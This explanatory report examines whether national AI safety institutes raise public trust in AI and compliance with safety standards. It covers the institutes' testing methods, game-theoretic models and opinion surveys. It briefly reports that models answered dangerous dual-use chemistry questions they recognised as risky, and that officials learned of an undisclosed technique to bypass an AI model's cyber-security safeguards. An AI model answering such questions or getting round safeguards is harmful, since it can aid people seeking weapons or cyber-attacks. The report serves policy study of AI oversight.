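# Whether national AI safety institutes affect public trust in AI and the enforcement of AI standards

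## What national AI safety institutes are and what they are expected to do

A national AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on standards for them, usually without the power to compel or punish companies. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within months. Supporters hope that people will trust AI more when a public body has examined it, and that AI companies will follow safety practices more closely when somebody competent is checking. Some critics doubt that a body without legal powers can do much to achieve either aim. Others think that the companies themselves, or ordinary laws, can do the job.

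### Origins and functions

The model for AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The US institute dates from the same month and sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three as a "first wave" and counts four more jurisdictions with something comparable: Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union, whose AI Office, unlike the others,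 is also a regulator that can impose sanctions. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen people.

The first three institutes each had technical staff, a place inside government, and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory powers helped, because a small expert body that regulates nobody avoids much bureaucracy and political trouble. They also think that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily might face stronger measures later. These advantages are slightly at odds, since the first comes from not being a regulator and the second depends on the possibility of future regulation.

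Most of the institutes' work is testing. An evaluation gives a model a series of tasks to see what it can do and how it behaves, especially where misuse or loss of control would do serious harm, as with cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models acting without supervision. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI's present name) describes three methods in its account of its first year. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to assess it quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through long scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students use AI, and the testers measure whether it helps them complete potentially harmful tasks. UK AISI evaluated 16 models that year. Some of this was pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the company releases it. Companies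 take part by agreement.

A recent American example of a test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US institute and released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes them as realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. More troublingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot see them in training, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

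Alongside this research, the institutes help write standards. A standard is an agreed description of how to do something well. Most standards are voluntary, and Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that they become binding only if a law refers to them. She argues that the institutes are well placed to contribute because they have in-house expertise and the credibility of a government body, and can bring companies and researchers together. Speed matters too, because the established international organisations typically revise a standard every five years, a very long time in AI. The US institute was still doing this work in late 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on draft guidance for measuring how much an AI model helps a person beyond what that person already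 knows.

The remaining function is cooperation, both at home and with other governments. Ten countries and the European Union announced an international network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) expected that regular exchange of information would let countries build trust in one another. This allied trust is one government's willingness to rely on another's tests, information and assurances. It differs from public trust, and either could exist without the other.

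### Changed names, changed mandates

UK AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, but its core task seems to have stayed the same. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), still gives its primary role as testing new types of models before and after release. Many people expected legislation to accompany the institute, but by October 2026 the government had not introduced the law Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, which would bind the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The government had taken a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it. In late 2024, UK AISI had written that the government planned to give it a statutory footing, which it called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

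The American body has changed more. In 2024 its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread AI safety practices, and support institutions and coordination around AI safety. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The tasks listed in the statement cover security, foreign (especially "adversary") AI systems and international competition, but the list does not contain the word "safety". It also makes CAISI industry's main point of contact within the US government for testing.

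On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and within a month the body had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the body is to establish "voluntary agreements with private sector SI developers and evaluators" and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Apart from the new abbreviation, both phrases and nearly all the rest of the text date from June 2025. The 2026 renaming therefore mostly changed the vocabulary and kept the new job that the body was given when it was renamed in 2025.

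### Trust, compliance and related terms

Public trust in AI is people's willingness to rely on AI systems, or on those who make and oversee them. Researchers measure it by survey answers or by behaviour. Trustworthiness is whether those systems or people deserve that reliance. For example, a person who steps into a lift without looking for the inspection notice trusts it, but whether the lift is trustworthy depends on its cable and brakes. People may put plenty of trust in a freshly painted lift with a worn cable and very little in a sound one that rattles.

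Compliance means doing what a standard, promise or law requires, for whatever reason. A lift owner who services the lift every year, as the rules require, complies whether the motive is conscience, the insurance premium or fear of a fine. Enforcement means checking whether somebody complies and imposing a consequence if they do not. For example, an inspector reads the lift's service log and shuts the lift down if two years are missing. An AI safety institute typically does some of the checking but imposes no consequences, so it can at most contribute to enforcement by somebody else.

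Much of the argument about AI safety institutes is about whether the alternatives, such as companies' own safety checks or US state laws, are substitutes for them or complements. In lift safety, for example, an insurer's engineer is a substitute for the city's inspector if the engineer checks the lift so thoroughly that the city need not send anyone. A rule that owners must keep a service log is a complement, because the log makes each inspection more informative and the prospect of inspection gives owners a reason to keep the log accurate. People who see a company's internal testing as a substitute will think the institute redundant, while those who see it as a complement will want more of both.

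### How an institute might raise trust

The claim that AI safety institutes increase public trust in AI assumes several steps: a government sets up an institute, the institute tests models, the public learns of the tests, and people become more willing to rely on AI as a result. No study appears to have measured the whole sequence, so the evidence covers only individual steps.

An institute's work can fail at the start if it cannot test models properly. Access depends on the companies' consent, and Araujo and colleagues mention press reports from 2024 that some companies were not cooperating with UK AISI, which UK AISI denied. Even a willing company may only let the institute query the finished model through its public interface, as customers do. Variengien and Martinet thought that thorough evaluation might need more, such as access to the model's inner workings or to a version from before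 the final stage of training.

The link between testing and public knowledge looks even weaker. UK AISI does not release all its results, because they often contain sensitive material. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told the US testing body to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In September, the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A November Associated Press story, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said the body had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research.

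That last statement is too strong if taken literally. CAISI's publications at NIST include draft guidance from November 2026, assessments from earlier in the year of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and joint work with UK AISI. But the guidance and the reports on Chinese models would be little help to someone in the United States who wanted to know what the government had found in the American models they use at work. Publication is also only a precondition for affecting public opinion, because a technical report that a few hundred specialists read will not change it much.

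If people do hear of the tests, whether they trust AI more should depend on the results, and a finding like the one from DualChem is, if anything, a reason to trust the models less. It should also depend on who does the testing. The same Associated Press story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reports that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded a related worry that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

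Trust could also rise because people misunderstand what the institutes' tests mean. UK AISI says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model as safe. Its stated purpose is to give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene, so its intended audience is mainly the state. But people who read that a government institute tested a model before release may well take this as a seal of approval. A survey would then record more trust even though the model was no more trustworthy.

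### How an institute might change what companies do

The claim about compliance is that an institute's findings put pressure on companies, which then change their practices. Producing those findings involves the same problem of access, as well as a problem of method. UK AISI calls evaluation "an open science" in which no single test settles how risky a model is, so a company that dislikes a result will often have grounds to dispute it.

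The source of the pressure is less obvious. It could come from embarrassment, which requires publication, or from the threat of a law, which has to be believable. That threat has probably weakened in Britain after more than two years without the promised legislation. CAISI seems unlikely to strengthen it either, since it has a mandate to work against regulation by other governments. Government purchasing may be a better source of pressure in the United States, where CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. A standard that an institute helped to write could also gain force later if legislators refer to it.

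An institute can also get a flaw fixed by reporting it to the company privately, since the company would rather not ship a flawed product. Secrecy doesn't hinder this and may help, because companies will probably show more to testers who keep their findings confidential. An institute could therefore do fairly well on compliance while doing almost nothing for public trust, and the confidentiality that gives it access to a company may also keep the public from learning anything.

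The company ultimately decides whether to act on a finding, and neither UK AISI nor CAISSI can fine a developer that ignores one. A developer that does respond may patch the specific weakness without changing the process that produced it. It might also have made the change anyway, since the large companies run their own tests for many of the same dangers. Crediting an institute with a change therefore requires a finding that came before it and some reason to think the company would not have made the change without the institute.

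## Theoretical models of testing, trust and compliance

Since no study has followed the whole chain from an institute's tests to public trust or company behaviour, some researchers have used game theory to work out what should happen in theory. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who seem to be doing better, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. The results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose. Nobody has measured those payoffs for real AI companies or institutes, so the models are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting what will happen.

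### A game of users, developers and regulators

Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator, drawn from three separate populations. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or does neither. The developer either complies with the safety rules, which costs extra, or violates them. The regulator either enforces the rules, which also has a cost, or does not. The payoffs are as follows, in simpler notation than the paper's.

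| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusts | complies | enforces | B | b − c | f − e |
| trusts | complies | does not enforce | B | b − c | f |
| trusts | violates | enforces | εB | b − u | f − e − v |
| trusts | violates | does not enforce | εB | b | f |
| stays away | complies | enforces | 0 | −c | −e |
| stays away | complies | does not enforce | 0 | −c | 0 |
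| stays away | violates | enforces | 0 | 0 | −e |
| stays away | violates | does not enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safe system is worth B to the user, and an unsafe one is worth εB, where ε is positive if the system is still useful and negative if it does the user net harm. The developer earns b when the user adopts, pays c to make the system safe, and loses u if a regulator punishes a violation. The regulator receives f whenever the user adopts, for instance through a tax on sales. Enforcing the rules costs the regulator e, and punishing a violator costs a further v.

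Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. Complying always costs a developer c, but saves u only if the developer meets both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator, which happens with probability x·z. On average, complying therefore changes the developer's earnings by u·x·z − c.

Suppose the penalty u is 5 and compliance costs 2. A developer then gains by complying only if x·z exceeds 0.4. If 90% of users trust AI and 60% of regulators enforce, x·z is 0.54 and the developer gains 0.7 by complying. If both shares are 60%, x·z is 0.36 and the developer loses 0.2. Distrust makes compliance less worthwhile because users in this version of the model cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Users who stay away therefore hurt careful and careless developers alike, and a violator without customers incurs no penalty.

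Regulators have even less reason to enforce the rules. In any two rows of the table that differ only in what the regulator does, the income f is the same, because it depends only on whether the user adopts. Enforcing subtracts e, and also v when a trusting user has met a violator. The average change from enforcing is −e − x·(1 − y)·v, which is negative whatever the three shares are. Regulators who don't enforce therefore always do better, and the others copy them.

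Enforcement therefore dies out, and without it compliance is no longer worthwhile. Users end up with unsafe AI if ε is positive and no AI if ε is negative. A heavier penalty makes no difference because nobody is left to impose it.

### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. One is a government reward, w, for each violator that a regulator catches. Enforcing then changes the regulator's earnings by −e + x·(1 − y)·(w − v), where e is the cost of searching for violators, x is the share of users who trust AI, y is the share of developers who comply, and v is the cost of punishing a violator. This change can be positive. In some runs, e is 0.5 and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5. If all users trust AI, enforcement is then profitable as long as more than a third of developers are violators. Once compliance passes two-thirds, the rewards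 no longer cover the cost of searching, so regulators enforce less and violations return. The simulations therefore cycle between high and low compliance. In the simulations with finite populations, the reward also had no effect where unsafe AI does net harm, because users never started to adopt AI.

The other remedy works through reputation. Users know whether a regulator does its job, and they trust AI only if it does. A lax regulator now loses the income f, so enforcing changes its earnings by −e + f·x + x·(1 − y)·(w − v). With f at 4, e at 0.5 and every developer complying, enforcement pays as soon as more than an eighth of users trust AI on these terms. This avoids the cycle because regulators have a reason to keep enforcing even when every developer complies. Full trust, compliance and enforcement can then last if the penalty exceeds the cost of compliance and the regulator's income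 exceeds the cost of enforcing. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcing to 5, more than the regulator earns, the remedy failed. Where unsafe AI still had some use, the remedy even reduced adoption, because users avoided systems that no regulator would vouch for.

Reputation looks like the better remedy in theory, but it requires users to know which regulators are good, and surveys suggest that few people feel able to judge who assesses AI safety best. Alalawi and colleagues propose that evaluators register their tests in advance, so that outsiders can see how vigilant they are, and that governments keep a register of models, so that users can match an evaluation to the system they use. Field experiments can test more directly whether auditors respond to incentives as the equations imply.

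### An institute that cannot punish

An AI safety institute without legal powers corresponds to u = 0. A developer then loses c by complying, however many users trust AI and however diligently the institute tests. Neither remedy changes this, because both affect only the regulator's gains. The developer's gain from complying is still u·x·z − c even in the reputation version, where users respond to the regulator's quality but learn nothing about the developer. If unsafe AI were still of some use to users, a well-regarded institute would, in this model, persuade people to adopt AI, and developers would then sell them unsafe systems.

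This is the critics' argument in its purest form. It is correct given the model's assumptions, but they leave out most of what an institute does. In the model, nobody learns anything about an individual developer, whereas an institute exists largely to find out what particular AI models can do.

The model also treats the tester and the punisher as one regulator, but in practice they can be different bodies. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute detects 80% of violations and another authority punishes 60% of the violators detected. A violator would then be penalized 48% of the time. If all users trust AI, this exceeds the 40% needed in the example above, even though the institute punishes no one.

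### Publicity, contracts and the threat of a law

Published test results could also move developers, if buyers act on them. The following extension is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. An institute tests a developer's model and publishes the result with probability p, and the result is correct with probability q. A share s of buyers will buy after a good result and refuse after a bad one. Everyone else ignores the results, and when the institute publishes nothing, all buyers treat safe and unsafe models alike. Buyers who follow a published result buy from a complying developer with probability q and from a violator with probability 1 − q. If b is what the developer would earn from selling to everybody, compliance now pays when

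u·x·z + p·(2q − 1)·s·b > c.

In this example, u is 0, c is still 2 and b is 10. If the institute always publishes, its results are right 90% of the time and 40% of buyers follow them, publicity is worth 3.2 to a complying developer, so compliance is worthwhile without any penalty. If the institute publishes only half the time, the value drops to 1.6 and compliance is no longer worthwhile. The value is also 1.6 if the institute publishes everything but is right only 70% of the time, and zero if its results are no better than chance. Penalties and publicity are substitutes in this formula. An expected penalty of 0.5 is far too small to make compliance worthwhile alone, but it is enough when added to publicity worth 1.6.

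The publicity term comes from the payoffs in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), where bad press is the only sanction. Users can pay for reports from a news outlet that investigates developers, follow a free outlet that guesses, or ignore the news. In the main runs, the investigative outlet is right 90% of the time. The payoffs imply that developers do better by complying once about 31% of users follow that outlet, so a body with no formal powers can change what developers do.

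It does not do so reliably, however. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the equations from about 1.17 million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no users. In runs that avoided this, safety tended to rise and fall in cycles. When most developers are safe, paying for reports seems pointless and users adopt any system offered, which makes it profitable to be unsafe again. Simulations with a finite number of players did escape the bad state, because players occasionally changed strategy at random. Cooperation still broke down if good reporting or safe development cost too much.

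*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) compares commentators who investigate developers with commentators who put the same effort into investigating regulators. Accurate reporting on developers can sustain safe development without an enforcing regulator, as long as a sale is worth more than the cost of safety. If commentators report on regulators instead, safe development again requires a penalty larger than the cost of compliance. An institute that examines AI models and publishes its findings is much closer to the commentator who investigates developers than to the regulator in the original game. This is probably the best theoretical argument that a body without the power to penalize can matter. The argument does not cover an institute that keeps its findings private, unless they reach someone else with leverage over the company.

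A more serious problem with publicity is that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the person using the AI, while many of the dangers that institutes test for fall on other people. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet has little selfish reason to drop a model because it would also help a stranger make a pathogen. The share of buyers who act on such a finding could be close to zero, and publishing it would then put little pressure on developers through lost sales. A scandal might have a larger effect than the formula allows, but *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists how scandals change developers' incentives as an open question.

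In theory, companies should want to disclose the quality of their products voluntarily. Economists call the argument unraveling: the best firm reveals its quality, the next best follows so that buyers do not group it with the rest, and eventually buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality. In practice this process often stops partway, as *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out, and AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a further problem from the economic literature, that disclosure cannot separate good firms from bad ones if it costs both the same. Any company can write a reassuring safety document, but a careless one will find it harder to get a good result from a competent outside tester, which gives an institute's findings some value that the company's own lack. This advantage shrinks if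 companies can decline the test or veto publication, because those with the most to hide will do so.

Government contracts avoid some of these problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists support for procurement decisions among the benefits of third-party evaluation. A government can make a good result a condition of purchase, see unpublished results, and has reason to care about harm to others. The American body's agreement to support evaluation for the federal purchasing agency could therefore have an effect even if nothing is published. The size of the effect depends on how much the government buys. In the example, a government that accounts for a tenth of sales and relies on results that are right 90% of the time adds 0.8 to the developer's benefit from complying, less than half the cost of compliance.

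The threat of a later law is harder to put into the formula, and none of these game-theoretic models includes it. The threat works only if the company's own conduct makes the law more likely or harsher, since a law that is coming anyway gives the company little reason to comply early. If a law would cost the company 20 and its violations raise the chance of that law by five percentage points, the threat is worth 1, which is again less than the compliance cost of 2. Companies can also free-ride, because good behaviour by one lowers the risk of legislation for all of them. This problem should be less severe in frontier AI than in most industries, because there are only a handful of companies and a scandal at any of them could plausibly lead to a law.

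### Trust as a reason to stop checking

The models so far treat trusting AI and adopting it as the same thing. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining trust as checking up on a developer less often. The same user and developer interact for ten rounds, and each check reduces the user's payoff. Some users always adopt and never check, some never adopt, and others check every round and leave if they find that the developer is unsafe. A more trusting type checks until it has seen three good rounds in a row, and after that checks only a quarter of the time.

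In this model, a developer earns 4 from each round in which the user adopts and spends 0.5 a round on safety if it complies. If the user never checks, a violator keeps selling, so complying is more profitable only if the penalty is more than 0.5. If the user does check, a violator sells once and loses the customer, so even without a penalty it averages only 0.4 a round, compared with 3.5 for a developer who complies. Once about 14% of users check, complying is more profitable without any penalty, even if all the others adopt blindly, so the users who check also protect those who don't.

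This means an institute can help without any powers, by making checking easier. Few customers could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, but many could read a page of results. In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, compliance depended heavily on the cost of checking when the penalty was only 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When checks cost little, developers converged on full compliance. When a check cost 0.5, compliance fluctuated. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually abandoned the technology.

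Low-cost checking cannot fully replace penalties, though. Once every developer complies, checking has a cost but no benefit, so users who never check do better and become more common. Bashir and colleagues show that if no users check, developers keep complying only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Compliance held up better in simulations where players learned by trial and error and tried random strategies fairly often. In these simulations, 56% of developers still complied when a check cost 2, half of what the AI was worth to the user, because random experimentation kept some users checking.

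In this model, more trust can do harm because people who trust AI check it less, and too few checks make unsafe AI profitable. If people took an institute's test as a seal of approval and stopped checking, the institute could make AI less safe while raising public trust in AI.

### Language models as players

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equations of the original game with language models. Copies of GPT-4o or of Mistral Large were assigned the roles of user, developer and regulator, told the payoffs and asked to choose. The players were generally more pessimistic than the theory predicts. In single-round games, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation moved the GPT-4o players towards trust and compliance, but with the same payoffs it moved the Mistral players towards no trust, no compliance and no enforcement. Over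 ten rounds, the GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral ones fell and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the players respond both to the payoffs and to attitudes picked up from training data. They may be right, but the effect changes direction depending on which language model is used. It is therefore poor evidence about how people would behave, and the experiments add little to the case for or against institutes.

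### How well the assumptions fit

The papers by Alalawi, Balabanova, Correia da Fonseca, Buscemi, Bashir and their colleagues share several authors and much of their mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusions from five separate groups would be.

Several of the shared assumptions fit AI safety institutes badly. The models include a large population of regulators who copy whichever earns most, whereas a country typically has one institute, so z is better read as the chance that this institute does a thorough job. An institute also doesn't usually earn more when people use more AI. Its budget comes from a government, which may care about many things besides adoption. The reputation remedy therefore works only if ministers notice that the public has lost confidence in the institute and respond by demanding better testing rather than cutting its funds.

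Some companies, such as OpenAI, build general-purpose models, and other firms adapt them for medicine, law or customer service. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this chain and finds that a weak safety standard for the adapting firms alone can make the final product less safe. The general-purpose developer can spend less on safety because it knows that the adapting firm must reach the minimum anyway. Appropriate standards for both kinds of firm avoid this and can leave both better off, since each can count on the other's investment in safety. The model assumes strict penalties for any firm that falls short, so the finding does not carry over directly to voluntary standards. It suggests, however, that an institute's advice could do harm if legislators turned only the part about adapting firms into law.

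The most important omission from these games may be national security. Governments test AI models partly because they want to know what an enemy or a terrorist could do with them. To illustrate, let m be what the regulator, or the government behind it, gains from doing the work regardless of who adopts AI. In the baseline model, the regulator then gains by enforcing whenever m is greater than e + x·(1 − y)·v. If e and v are both 0.5, an m of more than 1 is always enough, and the conclusion that regulators never gain by enforcing no longer holds. But a government that tests for its own security has no need to publish the results, and it may prefer to keep them from adversaries. The security motive can therefore make thorough testing more likely but publication less likely, and without published results ordinary customers have nothing to act on.

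## Surveys of public trust in AI, governments and companies

The reputation remedy in the game-theoretic models works only if people notice how well a regulator does its job and adjust their trust in AI accordingly. Opinion surveys are the obvious way to check whether they do. Governments have a practical interest in the answer, since 38% of UK adults in a poll by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos cited lack of trust in AI as a barrier to adopting it. The surveys show clearly that people want somebody to test powerful AI models. They offer much less evidence on whether people trust the bodies that would do the testing, and almost none on trust in specific, named institutes.

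### Support for testing and government powers

On 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whether they supported three possible rules for the most powerful AI systems. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results, 89% supported review by independent evaluators before release, and 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". The firm's shorter summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives the last figure as 80%. Support for the power to block differed little by party, at 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

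These figures probably overstate how settled people's views are. The four possible answers ran from strong support to strong opposition, with no option for undecided respondents. When another question in the same survey offered "I'm not sure", 35% chose it. Only 45% strongly supported the power to block, and the question mentioned no cost.

Gallup did mention a tradeoff in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. Respondents could choose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. This is better evidence than the Verasight figures, because 79% of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for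 the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of those who chose the rules were risking something they said was important.

One survey asked specifically about a proposed AI safety institute, before any existed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government unit, commissioned the pollster Deltapoll to question people in nine countries ahead of the November 2023 summit. Most respondents in every country said they would support a government-backed institute that evaluated powerful AI, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with 62% in Britain.

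Supporting oversight is also different from trusting AI, and supporters of oversight may even trust AI less. In the Gallup survey, 30% of those who preferred to keep the rules trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. People often want oversight because they are worried about AI. Strong support for an institute may therefore be a sign of low trust in AI, and is not evidence that the institute has raised trust.

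### Which testers people prefer

Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Among respondents, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. An AI safety institute does not fit clearly into one of these categories, because it employs specialists and is outside the industry but is part of the government.

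In the Deltapoll survey, 76% of respondents in Britain agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, 14 points more than supported a government-backed institute. The gap in Japan was 8 points. The two questions differ in other ways, so the word "government" may not account for the whole gap. But the pattern matches Gallup's and suggests that people care about a tester's independence from politicians as well as its competence. If so, the US institute officials' informal reports to a White House office could reduce public trust in the institute, at least among people who heard about them.

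*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND of 2,000 US adults from its American Life Panel, conducted in March and April 2025. The researchers first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher and 48% answered ten. The next question was about running these systems rather than overseeing them: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

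"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership, while the US government and private firms each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. This may be right for many respondents, but someone who distrusted every option would have given the same answer.

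More importantly, an institute does not manage or operate AI systems. People may be happy for a government to test these systems without wanting it to run them, so the moderate support for the US government in this survey is poor evidence about trust in a government tester.

Sargent and colleagues' statistical analysis is more informative. They estimated how the odds of choosing each arrangement, rather than "none of the above", varied with a person's other answers. For each additional point of importance that people gave to monitoring, the odds were about 23% higher for a multinational partnership, about 12% higher for the US government and about 9% lower for private firms. Over five points, such as from a five to a ten, the odds are 2.8 times as high for a multinational partnership and 1.7 times as high for the US government. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more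 likely to choose the US government or private firms. So those who most want oversight lean towards shared international control, which is mildly encouraging for the network of institutes, although respondents were not asked about the network itself.

### The government or the company

Verasight also asked respondents, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose the AI company Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

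"The model" was at the centre of a dispute that had begun six days earlier, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had built Fable on Mythos and added safeguards to keep users from Mythos's powerful cyber-security abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told the company they had acted after learning of a technique to bypass those safeguards. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

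Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would work on rival models that faced no such restriction. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process, and said the government had not followed one. President Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, because the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic restored access to Fable at the end of June, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work with the government.

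The respondents were therefore choosing between the two parties to a political dispute. Republicans preferred the government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, a wider margin than in the whole sample. Trust in the government was twice as common as trust in Anthropic only among the 44% who chose either, though Verasight emphasises in its report on the survey that Americans in general trust the government twice as much. Choosing the government could mean trusting any part of it, from the president down. The American institute had a part in the affair, since Anthropic said, according to CyberScoop, that the institute had stress-tested its new safeguards. The answer options did not mention the institute, so some of the 30% who chose the government may have been thinking of technical experts and others of the White House.

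More people gave an opinion on a more general question. When asked who should usually have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. On this question, support for the government was almost the same among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%). But people can want an elected government to make a decision without expecting it to make a good one.

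A poll from the previous month, May 2026, produced the opposite ranking. Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net score of −14, meaning that distrust exceeded trust by 14 points, and the federal government an even lower score. The two results are compatible because using AI is a different job from judging whether a model is safe. A survey about trust in "the government" is therefore hard to interpret unless the question specifies what the government would be doing.

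The gap between public support for AI oversight and trust in those who would provide it is clearest in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. If Pew's 67% and Verasight's 81% both describe the American public, at least 48% of Americans want the federal government to have the power to block a risky AI system and also doubt that it can regulate AI well.

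These views can be consistent, since some people presumably lack confidence in the government because they think it does too little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey across all 50 states in which 41% said that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said that it would go too far. People may also prefer poor government oversight to none, especially if they suspect the companies' motives. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought that the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they are mainly meant to benefit the companies.

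The public may therefore want an institute's work done without trusting the institute to do it. Low confidence in the government it belongs to is likely to make that trust harder to earn.

### Countries with and without an institute

If institutes substantially raised public trust, countries with one might show more of it. The best data for this comparison come from the polling company Ipsos (2025), which questioned 23,216 online adults under 75 in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. It asked whether they agreed that they trusted their country's government "to regulate AI responsibly". On average across countries, 54% agreed. Agreement was highest in Singapore (81%) and lowest in the United States (31%), both of which have an institute.

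*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* listed six countries with an institute or something comparable in 2024, and all six are in the Ipsos sample: the United States (31%), Japan (32%), Britain (39%), Canada (40%), France (42%) and Singapore (81%). The table gives unweighted averages for countries with and without an institute. South Korea and India could be classified either way because both were setting up institutes around this time, and the EU's AI Office could count as covering every member state.

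| How the countries are grouped | Average trust with an institute | Average trust without |
|---|---|---|
| The six countries above | 44% (6 countries) | 56% (24) |
| The same, leaving out Singapore | 37% (5) | 56% (24) |
| Adding South Korea and India | 47% (8) | 56% (22) |
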